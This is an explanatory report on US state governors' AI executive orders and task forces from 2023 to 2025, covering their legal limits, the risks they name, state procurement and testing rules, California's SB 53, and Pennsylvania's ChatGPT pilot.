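# US governors' executive orders and task forces on AI, 2023 to 2025

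## What did the governors order, and how far can such an order reach?

Between August 2023 and early 2025, the governors of at least fourteen US states, ten Democrats and four Republicans, signed executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is a written instruction that binds the agencies under a governor's authority without a vote of the legislature. Most of the AI orders set out how those agencies should study, buy and use the technology. Many also set up a task force, a temporary group of officials and outside members who study a subject and recommend action but cannot make rules.

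The count of fourteen comes from the National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes an April 2025 briefing for governors' lawyers. The association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty states in 2024, but it also counted executive-branch activity other than orders, such as a West Virginia partnership with a drug-discovery company.

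Most of the orders concern generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, images, code, audio or video on request. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 any state employee with a browser could use such a tool to draft a letter or summarize a case file. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia complained in his directive, the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that federal and state policymakers were moving too slowly. Governors also paid attention to what other states were doing. When Maine acted in December 2024, at least 26 other states had a similar group or were forming one, according to the preamble to the State of Maine's *An Order Establishing the Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force*.

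### Whom an order binds

A governor's power to issue these instructions comes from the state constitution and statutes, and it extends only to the part of government the governor runs. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) assigns several duties to agencies and departments "subject to my authority". That phrase excludes the legislature and the courts, and generally also local governments and separately elected officials. It is sometimes unclear whether a body is under the governor's authority. Under the State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 346*, an independent state authority counts as part of the executive branch only if the governor exercises executive authority over it, and the attorney general decides whether the governor does.

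A governor also cannot levy a tax or appropriate money by executive order. Those powers belong to the legislature, and the orders reflect that limit. Maine's task force had to find its staff "within existing resources", though it could ask other agencies and private entities for help, and its members worked unpaid. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised $600,000 for trials of AI in state agencies, but described the money as "proposed" budget funds, which only the legislature could grant.

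Governors also cannot use their ordinary authority over agencies to impose new legal duties on private companies that make or use AI. That takes a statute, or a regulation authorized by one. Orders do affect companies indirectly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that they may signal how regulators will apply existing privacy, civil rights and consumer protection law to AI. States can also set requirements through contracts. Kansas used a policy memo from its technology office to require state contractors to disclose their use of generative AI. Such a duty applies only to companies that choose to sell to the state.

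California's order ends with a clause, common in such orders, stating that it does not "create any rights or benefits, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". Suppose a California agency uses a chatbot to screen applications for a benefit, ignores the guidelines that the order calls for, and wrongly turns someone away. The applicant cannot sue over the agency's failure to follow the order. They may still have other grounds to sue, such as civil rights law or the statute that created the benefit, but the order adds nothing to those claims. Enforcement is left to the governor, who can press the responsible officials or replace those who serve at the governor's pleasure. *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) contains nearly the same clause.

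Even the instructions to state agencies can be mildly worded. California told its departments to "consider" pilots, which are small, time-limited trials of a tool before wider use. A department could therefore comply by considering a pilot and deciding not to run it.

### The orders, state by state

Most of the details below for Alabama, Massachusetts and Rhode Island come from MultiState's *States Studying AI*, which tracks state activity. "State use" means the government's own use of AI, and a dash means that a detail is unconfirmed.

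| State and governor | Date and number | Scope | Body created | Report due | Report delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, Evers (D) | Aug. 23, 2023; No. 211 | Whole economy, through the workforce | Task Force on Workforce and AI | No deadline | July 2024 |
| California, Newsom (D) | Sept. 6, 2023; N-12-23 | Mainly state use | None; existing agencies do the work | First report in 60 days; last items January 2025 | Purchasing guidelines, March 2024; others — |
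| Pennsylvania, Shapiro (D) | Sept. 20, 2023; 2023-19 | State use | Generative AI Governing Board | None required | Not applicable |
| Virginia, Youngkin (R) | Sept. 20, 2023; Directive 5 | State use, schools and economy | None | Dec. 15, 2023 | —; standards followed in January 2024 |
| Virginia, Youngkin (R) | Jan. 18, 2024; No. 30 | State use and schools | AI Task Force, announced October 2024 | — | Jan. 14, 2026 |
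| Oklahoma, Stitt (R) | Sept. 25, 2023; 2023-24 | State use and workforce | Task Force on Emerging Technologies | Dec. 31, 2023 | Yes |
| New Jersey, Murphy (D) | Oct. 10, 2023; No. 346 | State use and whole economy | AI Task Force | October 2024 | Yes |
| Oregon, Kotek (D) | Nov. 28, 2023; 23-26 | State use | State Government AI Advisory Council | 12 months after first meeting | Plan dated Feb. 11, 2025 |
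| Maryland, Moore (D) | January 2024 | State use | — | — | — |
| Washington, Inslee (D) | Jan. 30, 2024; 24-01 | State use | WaTech, an existing agency, leads | Guidelines over the following year | Five documents |
| Alabama, Ivey (R) | Feb. 8, 2024 | State use | Task Force on Generative AI | Nov. 30, 2024 | — |
| Massachusetts, Healey (D) | February 2024 | State use and whole economy | AI Strategic Task Force | Later in 2024 | — |
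| Rhode Island, McKee (D) | Early 2024 | State use | AI Task Force and AI Center of Excellence | — | — |
| Maine, Mills (D) | December 2024 | State use and whole economy | Maine AI Task Force | Oct. 31, 2025 | — |
| Mississippi, Reeves (R) | January 2025 | — | — | — | — |

Some of these instruments were meant to be temporary. The State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023) set up its task force to last only until December 31, 2023, about fourteen weeks after Governor Kevin Stitt signed the order. But Pennsylvania's order stays in force until a governor amends or rescinds it, and Virginia's 2023 directive has a similar clause.

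The Virginia IT Agency's *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026) records that Youngkin's task force published its report on January 14, 2026. Three days later, his successor, Abigail Spanberger, began issuing her own orders. Youngkin's orders did not lapse automatically when he left office, since the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* page links to a separate list of former governors' orders that remain in effect. None of Spanberger's orders up to late October 2026 has a title announcing the repeal of Youngkin's Order 30, but this is weak evidence that it remains in effect, because a clause in an order with a different title could repeal it.

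Spanberger added a new AI task force in September 2026 to respond to risks that AI companies create. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (2026) also lists five principles that data center developers "must meet to do business in the Commonwealth". Its language toward industry is much tougher than Youngkin's, but its instructions still go to the governor's own agencies. One of the first concrete ones gives a state office 120 days to publish a planning toolkit for local governments. California's Gavin Newsom signed another AI order the same month, which Teale (2026), in *Governors take major actions on AI*, described as an effort to boost oversight.

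### Mandates, boards and task forces

The orders took three main forms, and California's is the clearest example of a detailed mandate. It names the responsible agencies and a due date for most tasks. Within 60 days, the agencies had to give the governor a report on the uses and risks of generative AI, and each department had to list its high-risk uses. California's definition of a high-risk use includes a "consequential decision affecting access to essential goods and services"; other states word it differently. Guidelines for procurement (the rules and contracts a government uses to buy things) were due in January 2024. An analysis of threats to energy infrastructure and a set of protected environments for testing tools were due in March, and staff training and guidance on vulnerable communities in July. The last items, due in January 2025, were new contract terms and criteria for judging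 the effect on state workers. Washington's order is also a detailed mandate, and WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI* lists five documents produced under it.

Pennsylvania created a standing board instead. Its twelve seats go to senior officials or their designees, including the governor's chief of staff, the general counsel, and the officials responsible for the state's technology, data, privacy and purchasing. The board meets monthly. When an agency asks to use a generative AI tool, the board reviews the tool's bias and security, checks the request against ten "core values" in the order, and makes a recommendation. Like a task force, the board only advises, but its advice goes to the Office of Administration, which writes the state's technology policies and whose secretary chairs the board. The board has no end date, so it can also review tools developed after Governor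 Josh Shapiro signed the order.

Wisconsin and New Jersey chose advisory task forces. Wisconsin's studied only the effect of generative AI on jobs. According to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Governor's Task Force on Workforce and Artificial Intelligence*, the task force drew members from business, labor, agriculture and education, published its plan in July 2024 and disbanded. New Jersey's task force is "purely advisory in nature" under the governor's order, which gave it twelve months to report. But the order also required the state's technology office to write a policy for agencies' use of AI, and that requirement is binding whether or not anyone acts on the task force's advice.

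It helps to have legislators on a task force, because most recommendations that cost money or affect private firms need a statute, and legislators can introduce one. Alabama's task force included four legislators, and Maine's had legislators from both parties alongside seats for workers, a civil rights group and a consumer group. Maine's order also exempted the task force's records and deliberations from the state's public-access law, though it called for the task force to work in the open "to the extent practical".

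In December 2023, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, compared Kansas and the first seven states in the table. It judged California's order the most prescriptive and the most work for agencies, followed by the Kansas memo. Wisconsin's order, which had no compliance deadline, came last. The forum also considered Virginia's directive and Oregon's order less strict than most. Oklahoma stood out for telling every agency director to make one staff member an AI expert.

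That ranking measures what the documents demanded at one early moment, and Virginia's place in it was soon out of date. Six weeks later, Governor Youngkin signed Virginia's *EO 30*. It set a mandatory approval process for AI and required all executive branch agencies to follow the state's new standards, which also apply to suppliers. Virginia had gone from a directive to study AI to binding rules in four months. Grading advisory orders on their text alone misses the binding orders that may follow.

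### Inconsistent definitions of AI

In January 2025, Madeliene Dwyer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, published a review of the AI executive orders of 13 states and Washington, D.C. According to StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency*, Dwyer found that the orders generally acknowledged possible harms, favored starting with pilots, and put planning ahead of wide adoption. But they defined AI differently, as states generally wrote their own definitions and only a few referred to a common federal one. Dwyer recommended that government bodies within a state align their definitions.

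These definitions affect which systems a state's rules cover. Pennsylvania defines generative AI as technology that uses "predictive algorithms to create new content", including code and simulations, while Kansas lists fewer outputs. Virginia and Oklahoma cover all types of AI. A program that scores applicants for housing aid but generates no content is an automated decision system, meaning software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions about people. It may affect someone's life far more than a chatbot does. Virginia's standards would cover it if it uses AI. California's inventory would omit it because the inventory covers only generative AI, though another state rule might apply. Two states can therefore both report that they have listed their high-risk systems when their lists cover quite different kinds of software.

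### The federal background

The governors of Wisconsin, California, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Oklahoma and New Jersey had already acted on AI when President Joe Biden signed a federal order on October 30, 2023, so the first wave of state action did not follow from his. Biden's order was broader than any of theirs. In the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, it contained virtually every requirement found in the states. It also used the Defense Production Act, a federal statute, to require some companies to give the government information about powerful models and large computing clusters. The governors had cited no comparable power over AI companies.

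President Donald Trump withdrew the Biden order on January 20, 2025. This did not end the state orders, because their authority comes from state law. It also did not cancel the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued in 2023, on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. California's order had directed state agencies to build on that framework and on an earlier White House document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

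A more direct conflict with the states came on December 11, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says the order aims to limit states' ability to enact and enforce their own AI regulation. Lattof (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for Colorado's legislature, describes a plan to review state laws that the administration considers "onerous and excessive" and to preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. The order singles out Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination. But a president's order has limits much like a governor's. It directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Lattof reports that experts at a January 2026 seminar for state legislators expected the order to create administrative obstacles for states and to end up in court.

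Most of what the governors ordered lies outside this dispute. The Trump order directs White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but says the draft should exempt otherwise lawful state laws on state government procurement and use of AI. That exception applies only to the proposed legislation. The order also calls for a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws and for conditions on some federal grants, with no similar exception for either. Still, instructions to state employees on how to use a chatbot are an unlikely target because they don't burden the companies the order is meant to protect. Contract terms that bind AI vendors are a more likely target, and the procurement exception matters most for them.

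## Which risks did the orders and reports name, and what did they do about them?

The state documents cover three kinds of risk. An AI tool can make errors in a government service, treat some groups unfairly or leak private data. Criminals and hostile states can misuse AI, for example to break into computer networks. Advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, by helping someone build a weapon or by acting in ways that people cannot control.

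Most of the governors' orders instruct agencies about their own software, and they concentrate on errors, bias and privacy. Pennsylvania's board reviews each proposed tool for bias and security. Virginia's Order 30 guards against misuse of state data and requires a person to review AI outputs and make the final decision. California's order names a wider range of risks, and its preamble lists "bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, deception, and discrimination or bias" among the dangers that call for guardrails.

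California's order mentions bioterrorism in its preamble, which only gives reasons for the order, and no later section assigns an agency a task specific to bioterrorism. The order's two main studies of risk were a general report on the benefits and dangers of generative AI and an analysis of threats to the energy system.

### California's catalog of risks

State agencies finished California's general report, *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), in November 2023. They organized it using seven categories from the NIST framework: reliability, safety, accountability, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. They added an eighth, effects on workers, because the framework did not specifically address generative AI or California's circumstances.

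Within each category, the agencies compared generative AI with older kinds, such as fraud detection software. They called a risk "shared" if older systems pose it to about the same degree. An "amplified" risk is one that generative AI makes worse, for instance because the tools are cheaper or reach more people. A "new" risk comes from the ability to produce convincing text, images, audio and video. These are some of their examples:

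| Category | Shared with older AI | Amplified | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | None listed | Models go out of date | Fabricated information presented as true |
| Safety | None listed | Misuse in housing, health care or criminal justice | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Security | Data breaches | Corrupted training data | Inputs that manipulate a model into harmful actions |
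| Privacy | Collecting more data than necessary | Difficulty erasing personal data from a model | Recreating or inferring private details |
| Fairness | Lower accuracy for some groups | Discriminatory recommendations | Stereotyped content; weaker results outside English |

The agencies drew on published research and on comments from academics, companies and community groups. They did not estimate how likely any of these harms was, and they said the order of the categories did not indicate priority. The report therefore could not help a department with one security specialist decide whether to address fabricated answers or corrupted data first. None of the eight tables lists an AI system escaping human control. The large-scale harms in the report come from misuse, chiefly in the entry on weapons.

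The report gives more practical advice on how closely to monitor each tool. For low-risk tools, it suggests tracking use, time saved and output quality. For moderate-risk tools, staff should compare work done with and without the tool. For high-risk systems, the report calls for testing before launch, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. After launch, it calls for monitoring, public feedback and a way to appeal decisions.

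The agencies took their definition of "high-risk" from an existing California statute, which covers automated decision systems used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, jobs, credit or health care. The report also says that a person must review any AI output that leads to a decision about someone's eligibility for a public program. But it presents the oversight levels as "initial considerations" and leaves the rules to later guidelines.

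### Threats to the power grid

Section 2 is the part of California's order that deals most with catastrophic risks. Two state security centers, with help from the highway patrol, the military department and others, had until March 2024 to analyze how generative AI could threaten the state's energy infrastructure. The analysis had to include threats that could cause mass casualties or environmental emergencies. The agencies also had to plan similar studies of other critical infrastructure.

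Once they finished, they were to give the governor a classified briefing and, "where appropriate", make public recommendations. Those recommendations had to address how to test and monitor systems for unintended behavior, and how to keep them "under effective human control". That wording extends beyond criminals and hostile states to systems that fail, or act on their own, without anyone intending harm.

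The work was still going on six months after the deadline. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which houses both centers, had been working with the companies that develop the most capable AI models to analyze risks to energy infrastructure. It had also brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies. He told Cal OES to assess water systems next, then communications. The message does not mention a finished analysis or a briefing.

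The bill he signed that day, SB 896, put part of the order into statute, so a later governor cannot simply withdraw that part, but the statutory version is looser. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires Cal OES to analyze threats to critical infrastructure "as appropriate", give the result to the governor and send the legislature a high-level summary every year. It does not require public recommendations, and it omits the order's phrase about human control.

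As of late 2026, the state does not appear to have published the recommendations or any of the annual summaries. A state has good reasons to keep a list of its power grid's weak points secret, but the recommendations were the part meant for the public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis changed how anyone runs a power plant. Under the order's "where appropriate" wording, the agencies could have published nothing and still complied.

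A more visible response came in August 2026, when Newsom announced a program to defend state systems and critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), the state will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents, and every state agency will name an AI cybersecurity officer. The announcement says the program builds on the governor's orders of 2023 and 2026, but it cites no findings from the energy analysis. It cites two more recent developments, AI developers' disclosures that their systems could carry out sophisticated cyber operations on their own in controlled tests and federal cuts to support for state and local cybersecurity. One national service that shares threat information with local governments lost its federal funding in late 2025,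 and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now offers California's public bodies free enrollment in it.

### Civil rights as a principle

Governors have responded to bias in government services with statements of principle. Madeliene Dwyer's review for the Center for Democracy and Technology found that only three states, Maryland, Oregon and Washington, explicitly named civil rights as a priority in their AI orders. StateScoop reported that other governors used related ideas without the term.

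Maryland's order lists "fairness and equity" among the principles that must guide agencies. It warns that AI systems "can perpetuate harmful biases" and tells the state to take steps to reduce that risk, in order to avoid discrimination and "disparate impact", a legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Oregon left the details to its advisory council, whose action plan does not bind agencies by itself.

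Suppose a Maryland agency uses AI to flag suspicious benefit claims, and the tool wrongly flags Black applicants twice as often as white ones. The principle clearly applies, but the passage Dwyer quoted sets no limit on the difference in error rates and doesn't specify which "steps" it requires. The agency could hold a training session, keep using the tool and argue that it had complied.

A principle like this can still have some effect. A worried employee can cite it in a meeting before the agency buys the tool, legislators or journalists can quote it back to officials afterward, and a governor who cares about the subject can demand evidence. To have much more effect, the principle would need a test, such as a comparison of error rates before launch, and someone with the power to stop a tool that fails. Dwyer's most important recommendation was similarly that states should require agencies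 to manage the risks of their AI systems, including by monitoring them before and after deployment.

A later California order also mentions civil rights. Newsom issued it on March 30, 2026, and it requires the AI tools the state uses to protect privacy, support civil rights and reduce bias, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

### Virginia's case against new rules

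Governor Youngkin's task force in Virginia had the opposite worry, that states would regulate too much. The Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026) argues that existing laws, such as those on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection, intellectual property, defamation and child protection, already protect against "most societal concerns" about AI. It therefore says legislators should identify a gap in the law before passing a new rule, and make the rule narrow enough to fill only that gap.

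The task force set a second condition for regulation. Even where there is a gap, it wanted legislators to try other remedies first, such as voluntary industry standards, university research and financial incentives, and to regulate only when those are "demonstrably insufficient". Its main reason was that a compliance burden that is a minor inconvenience for a large company can keep a small one out of the market, so strict rules may protect the biggest firms from competition.

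Child safety is the only area the report repeatedly singles out. It warns that AI may expose students to harmful material and online predators, and asks regulators to make sure that "proper protections exist" for children, but it does not propose a specific child safety law. It does not mention catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control.

The strategy describes the task force as representing a wide and bipartisan range of perspectives. Its twelve appointees included academics, education specialists, a former police officer and four people from three policy institutes: the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress. No appointee is listed as affiliated with a labor union, civil rights group or consumer group, all groups that might have argued that existing law falls short.

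Asking what a new law would add is reasonable, since a law that only repeats an old one adds cost and confusion. But the report lists bodies of law without showing how any of them would apply to an actual AI case. It also gives no figures for its warning that early regulation drove away investment in Europe.

Youngkin had already used much the same reasoning in March 2025, when he vetoed House Bill 2094, which would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like. In his veto message, he argued that the bill would hold back investment and new jobs, that its rigid framework would not suit a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on startups without large legal departments. He also said existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers.

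Supporters of such bills usually reply that existing law is hard to use if you don't know that software was involved. A rejected tenant may never learn that a program scored the application, or that it scores some groups lower. House Bill 2094 would have required companies to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, and to explain unfavorable decisions. The task force came close to agreeing with the bill's supporters on this point. It called information disclosure one of the most effective forms of regulation and said citizens should know "whether and how AI was used" in decisions that affect them. If no existing law guarantees that, there is a gap in the law by the task force's own test.

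### California's route from a veto to SB 53

Newsom also vetoed a prominent AI bill, but he followed the veto with a study and then a law. The bill, SB 1047 by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main objections: the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous; it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data; and it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

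The objection about high-risk settings works well for bias, since a model that screens benefit claims is riskier than the same model writing party invitations. It works badly for weapons. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from what the model can do, and the person misusing it will not identify themselves as a high-risk user. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety.

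Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law "may well be warranted", whereas Virginia's task force argued that existing law was mostly enough. Newsom cited the infrastructure studies under his 2023 order as an example of the evidence he wanted.

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named three people to help develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The final report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify".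 It took no position on any particular bill and did not cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centers.

Several of the principles bear directly on the dispute over SB 1047. The group held that evidence includes predictions, simulations and lessons from other industries as well as harms that have already happened, so a state may act before a disaster. It recommended requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, supporting outside evaluations, and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents. It accepted that thresholds based on computing power or number of users are "often imperfect but necessary", provided the state can update them. In the final version, the group judged that evidence for two dangers had grown even since the March draft: AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction, and people could lose control of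 AI systems.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out most of the errors and biases that the governors' orders address.

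SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must also post a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, and report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

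The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law is "responsive to the recommendations" of the working group. The law does follow them on publication, whistleblowers and incident reports. It is weaker on verification, because developers need not hire outside evaluators to check their claims. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so the state may not hear about some near misses. SB 53 still defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, a threshold much like the one Newsom criticized in 2024. The threshold matters less in a disclosure law, because a company wrongly included has to publish documents rather than redesign its model.

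Only part of this came from the 2023 executive order. The order directed state officials to form a partnership with the Berkeley college that Chayes leads and the Stanford institute that Li co-directs, and the governor's office said the working group built on that partnership. The cybersecurity center that shared responsibility for the energy analysis now hosts the portal for SB 53 reports. But the order did not create the working group, which Newsom requested a year later, and it placed no duties on AI developers. Those duties came from the legislature, which had passed SB 1047 before the group existed. The legislature also originated CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that appeared in both SB 1047 and SB 53.

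## How did the orders change the way states buy, test and use AI?

A state can use its purchasing rules to set conditions for AI vendors and make agencies test a tool before relying on it. California's agencies wrote their conditions in enough detail that a reader can follow a purchase from start to finish.

### A purchase in California

California's March 2024 guidelines cover both "intentional" and "incidental" purchases of generative AI (State of California, 2024). A department makes an intentional purchase when it sets out to buy generative AI, such as a chatbot to answer residents' questions about a benefit program. In an incidental purchase, AI is only one part of a larger product, such as accounting software with a built-in writing assistant. The guidelines include incidental purchases because vendors were already adding AI to software that agencies used.

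The department first defines the problem it wants to solve and researches possible solutions. It must then invite written offers, because the guidelines ban purchasing methods that skip that step.

The next step is a risk assessment, which the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) made mandatory from July 1, 2024. The agency's current form, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), rates a tool as low, moderate or high risk on each of three points: how much damage a security breach could do, what data the tool handles, and what the department will use it for. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating. A public chatbot rates at least moderate, and high if it processes residents' personal information. The form also applies to free tools if employees enter state data into them.

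A moderate or high rating brings a second set of questions and a list of mandatory safeguards. A person must verify the tool's output, and the department must be able to provide the same service if the tool fails. The department must also explain how residents will know they are dealing with AI, and how they can correct or appeal an error. Since August 2025, the official who signs the form has had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer has reviewed it. Completed forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well departments answer the questions.

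The chatbot's first trial must take place in a "sandbox", a test environment approved by the state's technology department. California's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, part of the state's administrative manual, limits these early trials to public data and bars them from live systems. The department has to check the tool's accuracy and look for problems such as bias and fabricated answers. If the idea works, the department can build a basic version for closely monitored use with real data.

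### What the vendor must disclose

California has also loosened its rules on how vendors disclose AI. In 2024, bidders had to fill in a disclosure form, and the California Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, warned that it would disqualify any bidder who failed to submit one. The department dropped the form in February 2025. Under its *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), bidders must instead notify the state themselves if they are selling generative AI, or if their own use of it "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or their performance of the contract. Failure to report it "may" lead to disqualification.

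State policy gives examples of material uses, including writing source code, examining nonpublic data and drafting reports without human review. A consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot and then checks it carefully might therefore have nothing to disclose. The new rule lets vendors decide which uses are too trivial to report.

At the same time, California rewrote its standard contract terms to cover generative AI, and officials can now add special provisions for moderate- and high-risk tools. Under the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), for example, the state keeps ownership of any data it adds to a contractor's training data. Once a chatbot is in use, the contract manager must watch for biased or fabricated output and for AI features the vendor has added without reporting them.

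Newsom's order of March 30, 2026 may lead to checks on the vendors themselves. It gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards. The safeguards would cover illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI*. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest", since it asks only for recommendations. The order also lets the state's chief information security officer review federal decisions that label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a label improper, the state will issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from that company.

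### Who can refuse a purchase

In California, the buying department's chief information officer has the clearest power to block an AI purchase. The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300*, part of the state's contracting manual, requires purchasing staff to confirm with that officer that a purchase may proceed. The state can also reject a bid that carries too much risk. For moderate- and high-risk tools, the buying department must consult the state's technology department before it awards the contract, but the purchasing policy does not require the technology department to agree. IT projects that use generative AI go through a separate planning and approval process.

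Low-risk purchases face much less scrutiny. Since October 2025, California departments have been able to go ahead with buying common office tools as soon as they submit a short, partly pre-filled form (California Department of Technology, *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms*, 2025).

The officer who completes the first part of the risk form also clears the purchase. That officer probably understands the department's needs better than anyone at the state level, but may find it hard to rate a tool as high-risk when the department's director has already announced it.

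Virginia gives more control to the center of government. Agencies must register each use of AI and get approval for it, so a refusal can stop a tool that an agency wants and has the money for. By January 2026, agencies had studied or applied AI in more than 120 ways, but that total does not show how many systems were in operation. It also leaves out the number of requests that officials refused, which would be a better sign of how strict the approval process is.

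Washington State relies on guidance, including documents on high-risk uses and on procurement. Guidance can help a buyer recognize a bad product, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to block a purchase. Alabama's task force, set up to recommend how agencies should use generative AI, could not block one either, and Pennsylvania's governing board only advises.

### Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot

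Of these states, Pennsylvania published the most detailed trial results. The executive order behind its pilot lists ten core values: accuracy, adaptability, employee empowerment, equity and fairness, innovation, mission alignment, privacy, proportionality, safety and security, and transparency.

From March 2024 to March 2025, Pennsylvania gave 175 employees in 14 agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations. Surveys collected feedback from 136 of them, and some also joined focus groups or interviews. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 85% had a positive experience. Almost half had never used ChatGPT before. In the exit survey, participants estimated that they used it for 35 minutes a day on average and saved 95 minutes.

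Governor Shapiro converted this to eight hours per employee per week, as reported in StateScoop's *ChatGPT saving staff 8 hours per week, Pennsylvania governor says*. That figure assumes employees save 95 minutes on each of five working days, which adds up to 475 minutes, or just under eight hours. But the state classed 48% of participants as sporadic users, who used ChatGPT only as needed. Someone who saved 95 minutes on two days a week would save a little over three hours.

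It is also unclear whether participants subtracted the 35 minutes they spent using the tool. If they did not, the net saving would be an hour a day, or five hours a week for someone who used it every workday.

A bigger problem is that participants estimated the time saved themselves, and there was no comparison group doing similar work without ChatGPT. Participants were also volunteers, who were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and the state hand-picked the first group from among them. Researchers classed only 4% as nonusers but warned that the true share was probably higher, because people who gave up on ChatGPT may also have ignored the surveys. The 95-minute figure is good evidence that many participants found the tool useful, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much time a typical state employee would save.

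The pilot's findings about how people used ChatGPT are more reliable. Writing help accounted for 36% of the uses that participants reported, research and learning for 27%, and summarizing for 13%. Participants also named these tasks most often when they described being disappointed by ChatGPT. One participant asked ChatGPT for relevant court cases, looked them up and found that some did not exist. Participants had expected to use ChatGPT for about six kinds of task but reported using it for about half as many. Some found it hard to change their habits or lacked time to learn, and others were unsure which data they could enter.

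Staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 IT policies, totaling more than 500 pages, into 34. A human resources employee built a custom version that could search 3,600 job descriptions to help answer questions about classifying positions. Shapiro said that simpler job descriptions had cut hiring and onboarding from 90 days to 60, but the pilot report contains no data on hiring times.

The surveys covered employees' experience and their views of ChatGPT's accuracy. They did not test whether its output was fair to different groups of residents, though fairness is another of the order's core values.

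### What Pennsylvania did next

By spring 2026, more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI tools, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. Employees must complete training before they get access. The state has also met regularly with a group of union-represented workers and managers from its Department of Human Services to discuss how AI should fit into casework.

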